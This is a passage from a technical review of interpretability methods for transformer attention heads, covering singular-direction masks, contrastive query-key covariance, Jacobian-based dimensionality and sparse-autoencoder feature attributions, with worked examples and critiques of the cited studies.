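A head may need to respond to more feature pairs than its 64 pairs of singular directions can separate. In toy heads of width 5 with up to 10 chosen pairs, and of width 10 with up to 20, most singular directions still matched a single feature. The pairs with the lowest targets all shared the weakest singular directions. A head cannot separate such pairs. If it attends from A to a and from B to b, and both pairs share one singular direction on each side, it will also attend from A to b.

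This is a concern for Pythia, where the weakest singular directions often contribute most. If its heads are crowded in the same way, some of the directions that matter most on a prompt could be mixtures of features. A head would become crowded with fewer features if each needed several dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found some features in Llama 3.1 8B that need nine or ten.

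The learned decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids this limit by allowing more rank-one parts than the rank of the matrix. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few parts, and tests whether the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This requires a long optimisation instead of a standard matrix calculation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method split about 28 million weights of a four-layer model into 38,912 parts, and researchers have not yet applied it to models as large as those with public sparse dictionaries.

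In the same decomposition, a single query part and a single key part produced attention to recent tokens in several heads of the model's second layer. Removing that query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. A separate singular value decomposition of each head would split this mechanism into several directions that appear unrelated.

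Some shared features may still be recognisable from singular directions. Franco and Crovella found coordinated signals in which some singular directions were nearly identical in different heads. Comparing heads could reveal such duplicates, but if several heads detect a feature jointly, none of their singular directions has to match it.

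## Masking singular directions to find those a task needs

Tracing explains one attention decision at a time and leaves out most of what heads copy and MLP layers compute. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead looks for all the singular directions that GPT-2 small needs for a task, in both its heads and its MLP layers. The method keeps these directions fixed, unlike methods that learn a rotation. It trains only a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each direction, to reproduce the model's predictions using as few directions as possible.

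### How the mask works

Ahmad and colleagues split the QK and OV matrices of each head and the input and output matrices of each MLP layer into singular directions, after folding in the biases as Franco and Crovella did. A QK matrix has 64 directions, an OV matrix has 65 because of its bias, and the two MLP matrices have 769 and 768. The whole model has about 37,000.

For the OV and MLP matrices, the mask mixes activations from two runs. Let $x$ be the input to the matrix on the normal prompt and $x'$ the input on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly in a way that changes the right answer. If direction $k$ reads along $u_k$, writes along $v_k$ and has strength $s_k$ and mask value $m_k$, the output is

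$$\sum_k s_k\,\bigl[m_k\,(x\cdot u_k) + (1-m_k)\,(x'\cdot u_k)\bigr]\,v_k$$

Suppose the normal input has a component of 4 along $u_k$ and the corrupted input has a component of 1. A mask value of 1 passes on 4, a value of 0 passes on 1, and a value of 0.5 passes on 2.5.

Filling removed directions in this way gives later layers values close to those they normally receive, which avoids the main problem with zeroing. However, if a direction has a component of 4 on both prompts, the mask can drop it without changing the output, even if the model would fail if it were zeroed. The OV and MLP directions that the mask keeps are therefore those that carry the difference between the two prompts.

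For QK matrices, Ahmad and colleagues delete the masked part instead of replacing it with its value from the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt has nearly the same wording as the normal one, so a direction's contribution to an attention score can be almost identical on both. Replacing it would then leave the score almost unchanged, and training would drop a direction that the head needs. The same can happen in the OV and MLP matrices, where the researchers accept it. The QK directions that survive are therefore those the model needs, whether or not their values change with the answer, while the OV and MLP masks keep only directions whose values have to change.

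Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities $p_m$ are from the original model's $p$. The second adds a penalty for every direction kept. With $\lambda = 0.00015$, keeping a direction at full strength reduces the total loss only if it lowers the divergence by more than that.

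### How many directions survive

Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of three tasks, using 1,000 to 2,000 prompts, and tested each mask on other prompts. The tasks were IOI, gender pronouns ("So David is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he") and greater-than ("The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" should continue with a number above 14). They counted a direction as kept if its mask value was above 0.01.

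| Task | Directions kept | Divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | about 3,200 (8.7%) | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Gender pronouns | about 1,200 (3.2%) | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |
| Greater-than | about 1,800 (4.8%) | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |

A divergence of 0.21 means that a token drawn from the original model's predictions keeps, on average, about 81% of its probability. Exact match appears to be how often the two models' top answers agree.

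The pronoun mask works well. The IOI mask lowers accuracy by nine percentage points, and on the greater-than task the masked model usually gives a different answer from the original model. The new answers may still be right, since many numbers are correct in that task, but without an accuracy figure it is hard to accept Ahmad and colleagues' statement that pruning had minimal impact.

Ahmad and colleagues also say that the learned masks gave a much lower divergence than keeping random singular directions or those with the largest singular values, but they publish no numbers for this comparison. The comparison also tests only the choice among singular directions. It can't show whether singular directions are better than other axes, because they did not train masks on randomly rotated directions.

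### What the name-mover heads split into

In the IOI masks, the name-mover heads had higher average QK values than most other heads, so the results match the circuit found by path patching on which heads matter. Ahmad and colleagues then looked at which tokens scored highly on each QK direction the masks kept.

In head 9.6 they describe three roles:

- The 1st direction detects the start of the text, scoring the first token 20 to 25 times higher than later ones. Its mask value is 0.53.
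- The 7th direction separates names from verbs. It gives names an average score of 3.5 and verbs −4.4, and has a mask value of 0.64.
- The 28th direction responds to names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. Its mask value is 0.97.

The head divides its scores by 8, so the gap of about 8 between names and verbs has a moderate effect. This direction alone multiplies the weight on a name relative to a verb by about 2.7. The label for the 28th direction is less convincing, because "and" scored 2.9 to 3.9, higher than some second mentions of names.

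Head 9.9 also has directions that detect the first token. Its 16th direction scores the second mention of a name 2.3 lower than the first. This looks like the inhibition signal, but the comparison does not test the hardest choice in IOI, which is between "Mary" and the *first* "John". In head 10.0, the 20th direction favours the correct name in only 54 to 59% of cases, not much better than chance.

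Several directions with different token preferences seem to coexist in each of these heads. However, Ahmad and colleagues assigned the roles by reading the scores and did not remove the directions one at a time to test whether IOI performance changed as expected from each role. The mask may have kept the first-token direction only because QK directions have no fill, so deleting it would disturb the head's attention sink.

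### Directions that raise "he" or "she"

Ahmad and colleagues altered individual directions in the pronoun task. Each OV direction writes along a fixed vector, which the unembedding matrix turns into a fixed pattern of logits that they call a logit receptor. The prompt affects only the number that multiplies this pattern. For example, the strongest direction of head 10.9 raises the logits of "her" and "she". Its multiplier averages 0.65 on prompts about women and −0.27 on prompts about men.

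The strongest direction of head 11.7 also raises feminine words, and its singular value, 22, is more than twice as large. But its mask value is almost zero, because its multiplier is 0.77 on prompts about women and 0.76 on prompts about men. It pushes towards feminine words by almost the same amount in both cases, so the corrupted run supplies almost all of its contribution. Readable outputs alone are therefore not enough to choose the directions that distinguish one answer from another. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs the directions of MLP weights in a similar way, as a detector of an input pattern and the output it controls, but doesn't train a mask.

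To test the gendered directions, the researchers replaced their multipliers with the averages for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also tried amplifying the change.

| Amplification | "he" answers switched to "she" | "she" answers switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

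The first row is the most informative because its multipliers take values that are normal for the other gender. On prompts about men, the logit difference between the right and wrong pronouns fell from 2.5 to −1.1. On prompts about women, it fell from 2.8 to 1.0, which was usually too little to change the answer. Replacing just the masculine directions switched only 8.9% of "he" answers, so no small subset of the directions controls the pronoun by itself.

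The perfect scores require amplification and are unsurprising. These directions were candidates because they write towards gendered words, so a large enough push along them has to change the pronoun. There is no comparison with other directions to show how special these are. The change is made at the end of the model, so the test measures only their direct effect on the logits.

### A sufficient set may not be the only one

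If a mask succeeds, the directions it keeps are enough to approximately reproduce a behaviour when the others carry corrupted values, but a different set might work equally well. If two directions supply the same signal and the model needs only one, the penalty favours dropping one of them, and the loss doesn't determine which.

In head 6.9 on the greater-than task, one direction gave its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year on 83% of prompts, with an average score of 4.3, but its mask value was almost zero. Another direction did so on 67% of prompts, with an average score of 4.9, and had a mask value of 0.99. The dropped direction may be a partial duplicate that another training run would have kept.

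One could test this by training masks from several starting points and comparing them, or by removing the chosen directions and trying to train a second mask on what remains. Ahmad and colleagues report neither test. They acknowledge that their objective rewards matching the output and does not establish the causal role of each direction.

A mask can also miss directions whose effects cancel out. Suppose one dropped direction adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, although removing either alone would change the prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, guards against this by testing removals in any combination.

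Circuits made of whole components have similar weaknesses. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for several ideal properties, including having no redundant connections. The two hand-built circuits met these properties well. The four discovered in trained transformers did not strictly meet them, though they were far from random parts of the model.

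### How many directions of a layer affect the output

A mask counts directions across the whole model for one task. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a count for a single layer on a chosen set of texts. They start from the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every logit $y$ for a small change in the residual stream $h_L$ at layer $L$. They multiply it by its own transpose, which squares the effects, and average over the texts:

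$$J_L(x) = \frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial h_L(x)}, \qquad \Sigma_L = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J_L(x)^\top J_L(x)\bigr]$$

For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top \Sigma_L v$ is the average squared effect on the logits of a small step along $v$, per unit of squared step length. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma_L$ are these squared effects along its own perpendicular axes. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank of $\Sigma_L$:

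$$\kappa = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

In a layer with two directions, if steps along both have the same effect, each has a share of one half and the effective rank is 2. If the first has three times the effect of the second, the squared effects are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.38. The effective rank is 1 only if the second direction has no effect.

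Calculating $\Sigma_L$ exactly would require thousands of backward passes for every text, so Sarkar and Deka estimated $\kappa$ indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders of seven sizes for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million entries. They approximated how much removing each entry would change the model's output. They set a threshold that 328 entries (2%) in the smallest dictionary passed, and used the same threshold for the others. In the largest dictionary, 1,427 entries passed. A curve fitted to the four largest dictionaries levels off at 1,990, or 86% of the layer's 2,304 dimensions.

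This is weak evidence that the layer uses most of its dimensions. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the largest possible value. Dictionary entries are also not independent dimensions. In another series of autoencoders, which let more entries be active at once as the dictionaries grew, 28,801 entries passed the threshold.

The number of directions above a threshold also doesn't have to match the effective rank. Sarkar and Deka treat this number as a lower bound, but in the two-direction example a low threshold would count both directions, while the effective rank is 1.38.

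They report that $\kappa$ is the same at different depths and in models of different sizes, but they have no separate measurements of it. They found 328 entries at each of eight layers of Gemma-2-2B and in the larger Gemma-2-9B because they reset the threshold each time to pass 2% of 16,384 entries. The threshold did fall by a factor of 20 between layers 1 and 23. Applying the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model gave 336 entries instead of 328, which suggests that the two sets of scores have similar distributions but does not measure either model's dimensionality.

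### Direct measurements and their limits

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated Jacobians directly on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They used the same effective-rank formula but measured the effect on the final residual-stream vector instead of the logits.

| Model | From | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | the last layer | about 436 of 4,096 |
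| Llama 3.1 8B | the first layer | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | the first layer | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | the first layer | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | the first layer | about 326 |

Training therefore concentrates the effect of early changes in fewer directions. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's input directions persist to the end, and that this limits how many independent features the model can carry through. But the other directions can still have an effect when the effective rank is low. If one direction has an effect of 100 and 1,000 others have an effect of 1 each, the effective rank is about 2.5, yet a task could depend on any of the 1,000.

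These figures need not conflict with an estimate of 1,990 for the middle of another model, partly because averaging over prompts can raise the effective rank. For example, if only one direction matters on one prompt, and only a perpendicular direction matters equally strongly on another, the effective rank is 1 for each prompt but 2 for the average of their squared Jacobians. A layer could therefore use very few dimensions on each text but nearly all of them across many texts.

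The order of squaring and averaging matters too. If a step raises a logit by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the average effect is zero but the average squared effect is 4. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that averages Jacobians over many texts to translate a model's activations into words. In four open models, they found that the average Jacobian could have very different singular values from the individual Jacobians.

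A Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes. If a head divides its attention between two tokens, the rate at which the first token's weight $p$ changes with its scaled score is $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 at a weight of 99%, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the directions that keep attention on the first token appear almost unimportant in the Jacobian. But lowering the score by 6 would cut the weight from 99% to about 20%. Patching a direction with its value from another prompt can change the score that much, so it can reveal a causal role that barely shows in the Jacobian.

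## Contrasting matched and mismatched tokens in Llama and Qwen

A learned mask finds directions that a task needs, but the researcher must still work out what each one represents. Lee and colleagues instead start with a feature they can name, such as "is a fruit", and search for the directions along which an attention head compares that feature between two tokens. They derive these directions from the model's activations on contrasting pairs of tokens, not from the weights alone.

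### Contrastive covariance

Write $q$ for the destination token's query and $k$ for the source token's key, whose dot product is the attention score. Each has 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of tokens that match on the chosen feature. For each pair, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices.
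2. Do the same for pairs that do not match on the feature but are otherwise alike.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Split the difference into singular directions.

The matrix from step 3 is the contrastive covariance:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

Consider a head of width 2. The first entry of every query and key is 1 for fruit and −1 for vehicles, and the second is 1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones. In pairs that match on the first feature, the product of the first entries is always 1, and in pairs that don't, it is always −1. If number agrees equally often in both groups, the average product of the second entries is the same in both and cancels. The two remaining entries of the matrix multiply one feature by the other, and they average zero if the features are independent and each averages zero.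 So

$$\Delta C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

which has rank one and points along the first axis for both queries and keys.

A feature can also consist of several numbers, collected in a vector $z$. Suppose a matrix $B$ writes the feature into the destination's vector and a matrix $A$ writes it into the source's. If $z'$ is a mismatched value, then

$$\Delta C = W_Q^\top B\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] - \mathbb{E}[zz'^\top]\bigr)\,A^\top W_K$$

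For a feature with four independent numbers, the bracket has rank four, and so does $\Delta C$ if the head keeps all four distinct. The singular directions on one side then span the feature's query subspace, and those on the other side span its key subspace. Real data is noisy, so Lee and colleagues set the rank to how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared singular values). With singular values of 10, 3 and 0.5, the first two supply 99.8%, so the rank is 2.

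*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar subtraction to make a model pay more attention to passages that a user marks. Ge, Liu and colleagues prove that a direction that behaves identically in both groups contributes nothing to the difference, however strong it is in each. On Qwen3-8B, their method raised accuracy at naming people's occupations from marked biographies from 76.2% to 89.6%, but an earlier method that decomposes the two matrices separately reached 88.7%. The two methods also weight heads differently, so the 0.9-point gap may not come from the subtraction.

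### A toy task with known features

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a small attention model whose features they had designed. Each item in a list had two hidden features and a label. A final token had the same feature values as one item, and the model had to attend to that item to retrieve its label. The researchers varied how many dimensions each feature had and used heads of width 8 and 16.

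The method recovered the true rank of each feature as long as the two ranks summed to no more than the head's width. The researchers then exchanged the parts of two items' keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Attention moved from the correct item to the other, while exchanging random subspaces of the same size had less effect. This control becomes less informative as the features take up more of the head's dimensions. In a head of width 8, any 8-dimensional subspace is the whole space, so even a random exchange swaps the complete keys.

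Recovery failed when the features needed more dimensions than the head had. Two six-dimensional features in a head of width 8 must share at least four dimensions, so no method could give each a separate subspace. To see what the model did instead, Lee and colleagues wrote the attention score in terms of the features themselves:

$$q^\top k = z_q^\top\, G\, z_k$$

Here $z_q$ and $z_k$ list the values of both features at the two tokens, and each entry of $G$ gives how strongly two of these values interact. When the features were continuous and the head was wide enough, $G$ was close to diagonal, so each value interacted almost only with its counterpart. In narrower heads, values from one feature also interacted with values from the other, a form of superposition. Lee and colleagues suggest that the head can tolerate this because the softmax favours the highest score and suppresses small errors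 in the others.

### Categories in filter heads

The first test in a language model used heads that pick items of a requested kind out of a list. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found these heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and named them filter heads. They took the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that listed different items and asked for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit from the new list 86% of the time. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. The queries therefore encode what kind of item to look for, and the keys encode what each item is.

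The model also depends on these heads. Preventing 79 of them, less than 2% of the total, from reading the list cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. However, the same heads could select people by profession but not words by rhyme, and the inserted queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. The model then seems to mark each item as a match or not while reading it, so it has less need to compare a query with the keys at the end.

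Lee and colleagues looked for such heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using 2,000 prompts with the question after the list. They kept the three heads that most favoured the requested items. For each category, they paired the last token of the prompt with items in the category to form matching pairs, and with the other items to form mismatched pairs.

The contrastive covariance had rank one for each of the five categories tested (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries). In the subspace spanned by the five directions, one axis separated queries from keys, and on the next two, each category's queries lined up with its keys. On 1,000 new lists, the researchers replaced the keys' components in this subspace with those from another category. This shifted attention from the requested item to one of a different kind, much more than the same change in a random five-dimensional subspace did.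 Some attention stayed on the requested item, so these heads probably use other features too.

The ranks of one are weaker evidence about how the model stores categories. All the pairs for "fruit" come from prompts that ask for fruit, so the query hardly varies. If it did not vary at all, each average would be that query multiplied by an average key. The difference between the averages would then have rank one even if the keys used ten dimensions to represent fruit.

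### Binding features

A harder case is binding, or keeping track of which things belong together. A prompt might state that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, and then ask which box the jam is in. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to find the answer. A model can use the order of the pairs ("the second pair"), the identity of the item ("the pair with the jam"), or a pointer to the answer that an earlier step has retrieved. They patched the last token's vector in Gemma-2 2B on prompts with 20 groups of items. Order controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for the middle groups. Many of the other answers were near the position that order would have picked.

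Lee and colleagues looked for order and identity inside individual heads, using 3,000 prompts with nine item–box pairs each. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The right box matches the question on both features at once, so the researchers needed a different contrast for each:

- For order, they shuffled the pairs but always asked about the same item. The matching box is the one at that item's position, and the mismatched boxes are all the others.
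- For identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the item in question, for example "jam" with "pen". The contrast is between the same box in the two versions, so its position is the same and only the item differs.

The order feature usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity feature 9 or 10. The identity rank levelled off as the researchers used more items, so its closeness to the number of items in the nine-item prompts may be a coincidence. With so low a rank for order, the nine positions cannot all have perpendicular directions. If neighbouring positions overlap, that would fit the near misses in the middle of long lists, although nobody has tested the connection.

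In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues altered the keys of the correct box and another box chosen at random. Changing either feature alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and changing both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. They also ran the category and binding interventions on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, is a simpler way to find the order feature. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that researchers used it in 2024 to find a low-rank order subspace in item vectors, and that patching along this subspace changed which things the model treated as belonging together. Lee and colleagues likewise saw order in the first few principal components of queries and keys. But these components do not give the order feature's rank, and they did not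 show where the identity feature lies.

### When the pairs do not match perfectly

The subtraction removes another feature only if that feature agrees equally often in both groups. In the example with fruit and vehicles, suppose number agrees in 80% of the matched pairs but only 50% of the mismatched ones. The second diagonal entry of $\Delta C$ is then 0.6 instead of zero. This entry accounts for 8% of the squared norm, so the 99% rule counts a second dimension and attributes it to the wrong feature. A gap of 11 percentage points, rather than the 30 in this example, would be enough to cause this error.

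The order contrast has a flaw of this kind. If every prompt asks about the jam, the matching box always holds the jam and the mismatched boxes never do, so the subtraction does not remove any comparison of identities. Because the item never changes, this comparison can add only one dimension, but that could be one of the two or three that Lee and colleagues found. To guard against this, they tested their interventions with questions about items they had not used to find the subspace, where a direction specific to jam should be of little use.

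### Whether both sides take part

The interventions on binding changed only the keys. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed both queries and keys in a related task, where a sentence swaps the contents of two boxes before the question. They averaged the queries and keys of selected heads for each position in the original list, and used the differences between these averages to shift a query or a key from one position to another. If a head matches queries to keys, shifting either should redirect its attention, and shifting both should cancel out. The table gives the change in the log of the ratio of attention to the new position to attention to the original one. A change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14.

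| What the intervention shifts | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |

Gemma behaves as matching predicts. In Llama, shifting the query had no more effect than a random change, and it barely cancelled the effect of shifting the keys. This is hard to reconcile with the aligned queries and keys that Lee and colleagues plotted for Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. However, the tasks and heads differ, and a difference between averages can miss a feature that the model stores in a more complex way. Changing the order and identity parts of the query in Lee and colleagues' task would help resolve the discrepancy.

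Redirecting attention did not always change the answer in Oh and Demberg's test either. In Gemma, shifting only the keys of the boxes moved attention by 1.92 but changed the logit difference between the two candidate answers by just 0.04. Shifting only the keys of the objects, the possible answers in this task, changed the logit difference by 4.35. Lee and colleagues measured only the effect on attention.

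### How much of the score the features explain

An attention score is linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues could divide it exactly between the two binding features and a remainder:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Multiplying each part by a token's key gives that part's share of the token's score. In the illustrative prompt, the head relied more on identity than on order, perhaps only because the identity subspace has more dimensions. The split also revealed errors that might not have been visible in the attention weights. The order part added to the score of one wrong box, and the identity part added to the score of another.

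Part of the scores belonged to neither feature. Some of this remainder may be equal for every token and so have no effect on attention, and some could come from features that nobody looked for, such as the pointer to the answer. The shares also depend on which feature the researcher removes first, because any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards that feature. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions.

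### Features that the researcher defines

The method can find only features that someone has thought to look for, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the units the model uses. In their toy model, for example, they defined several continuous values as a single feature, but the near-diagonal $G$ shows that the head compared each value separately. The contrast correctly recovered the subspace for the whole feature but did not reveal this division.

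Changing a subspace may also affect concepts other than the one it is named for. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders and other feature-finding methods on known concepts such as sentiment and tense. Most features responded to only one concept, yet steering with a feature often affected several. Moving attention from fruit to animals by changing a subspace shows that the subspace carries category, but a researcher would also have to check that the same change does not affect unrelated comparisons.

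Lee and colleagues see decomposition without human labels as the natural next step. They expect it to be difficult because features differ in rank, and because several components may have the same visible effect, such as attention to the same token, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* offers one such decomposition, using learned rank-one parts to write a head's QK matrix as a sum over pairs of a query part and a key part. However, a feature with nine or ten dimensions, such as the identity of an item, would be spread over many of these pairs, and a researcher would still have to recognise that they belong together.

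## Explaining attention with sparse dictionary features

Contrasting matched and mismatched tokens works only if a researcher already knows which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its candidate directions from the model's activations. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction is most active to work out what it represents. The autoencoder's dictionary has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, unlike the singular directions on one side of a head.

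### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for a token's vector as

$$x = \sum_k f_k(x)\,v_k + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_k$ is a dictionary direction of length one, and $f_k(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most directions on any one token. The bias $b$ is the same for every token, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the other terms do not reproduce. To calculate the activations, the autoencoder multiplies $x$ by a second learned matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation.

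Suppose a dictionary for two dimensions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (1.3, 1.6). The first two directions reproduce it exactly, with activations of 1.3 and 1.6. The third direction alone, with an activation of 2, gives (1.2, 1.6) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0). Using only the third direction adds 0.01 to the squared error but cuts the total activation from 2.9 to 2, so it gives a lower loss if the penalty per unit of activation is above about 0.011.

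Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 dictionary entries per dimension. The reconstruction error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. They added this error back to the autoencoder's output, which makes the sum exactly equal to the original representation, and treated each feature activation and each error as a part of the model that they could patch.

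### Ranking features by their effect

To measure a feature's importance, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric $m$ was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in $m$ on the first prompt when its activation takes the value it has on the second. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from the gradient:

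$$\text{effect}_k \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_k}\,\bigl(f_k^{\text{patch}} - f_k^{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

If a feature for plural nouns rises from 0 to 3, and $m$ grows by 0.4 per unit, the estimated effect on $m$ is 1.2. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points between the two values. They kept the features with the largest effects and chose the connections between them in a similar way.

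Ranking features by effect gives a different order from ranking them by correlation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared the two on four combinations of model and autoencoder. When ablating a feature changed the output, gradient estimates predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in 17 to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

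In tests of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. The same procedure needed about 1,500 single coordinates to account for half. This comparison is biased in the dictionary's favour, because each error term is a whole vector that can carry many features. The model performed much worse when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms in the residual stream.

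A second experiment gives better evidence that the features are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set, it identified the profession correctly only 62% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87% of the time. The researchers read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and deleted 55 that they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining on the original biographies. Deleting 55 coordinates chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy to only 75.5%.

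### Attention scores as products of features

Researchers at Anthropic later connected features into attribution graphs, in which each connection gives one feature's contribution to another. To keep these contributions linear, they froze the attention weights at the values from the original run. A graph could therefore include a connection between two tokens without explaining why any head attended from one to the other. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with QK attributions. They rewrite both vectors in the score formula as dictionary sums:

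$$\text{score}_{ij} = \Bigl(\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,v_k + b + \varepsilon(x_i)\Bigr)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Bigl(\sum_l f_l(x_j)\,v_l + b + \varepsilon(x_j)\Bigr)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features, $f_k(x_i)\,f_l(x_j)\,v_k^\top W_{QK}\,v_l$, plus terms that involve a bias or an error on at least one side. With normalisation held fixed, the terms add up exactly to the score. Rotary position encoding also requires a matrix that depends on the tokens' positions.

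One of their prompts mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". Suppose that only two features are active on each token. The final "Mary" has a feature for the word "Mary" at 2 and one for names of aunts or uncles at 1. The source token, "Sue", has a feature for the token after "Mary" at 3 and the aunt-or-uncle feature at 2. If the head's weights link "Mary" to "token after Mary" with a strength of 1.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 to the score. With invented values for the rest, the full expansion might be:

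| Destination part | Source: token after "Mary" | Source: aunt or uncle | Source: bias | Source: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Aunt or uncle | −0.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Bias | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two matching pairs contribute 13 of the total 15.9. The head makes two nearly independent comparisons, so a single pair of singular directions could not reproduce this part of its score. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, along with several other interactions. One of these, between the destination's bias and features for names in general, gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to names.

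Real tokens have more active features. With 100 on each side, a head would have 10,000 feature pairs, compared with the 64 terms that singular directions give for a head of GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. Features have an advantage over singular directions because both sides of each term already have a description.

### Head loadings

Explaining one head's score is useful only if that head matters to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore divide every connection in the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ on token $j$ and a target feature $t$ on token $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

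$$\text{loading}_h = A^h_{ij}\; f_s\, f_t\; v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Suppose the two activations are 2 and 3. A head with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV strength of 0.4 between the features has a loading of 1.2. Another head with a weight of 0.9 but a strength of 0.05 has a loading of only 0.27, although it attends more.

The formula requires features at every layer. The number of routes a connection can take through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer, so that every connection crosses only one layer. However, contributions through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

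### Induction and multiple choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". This continuation of a repeated pattern, or induction, takes two steps:

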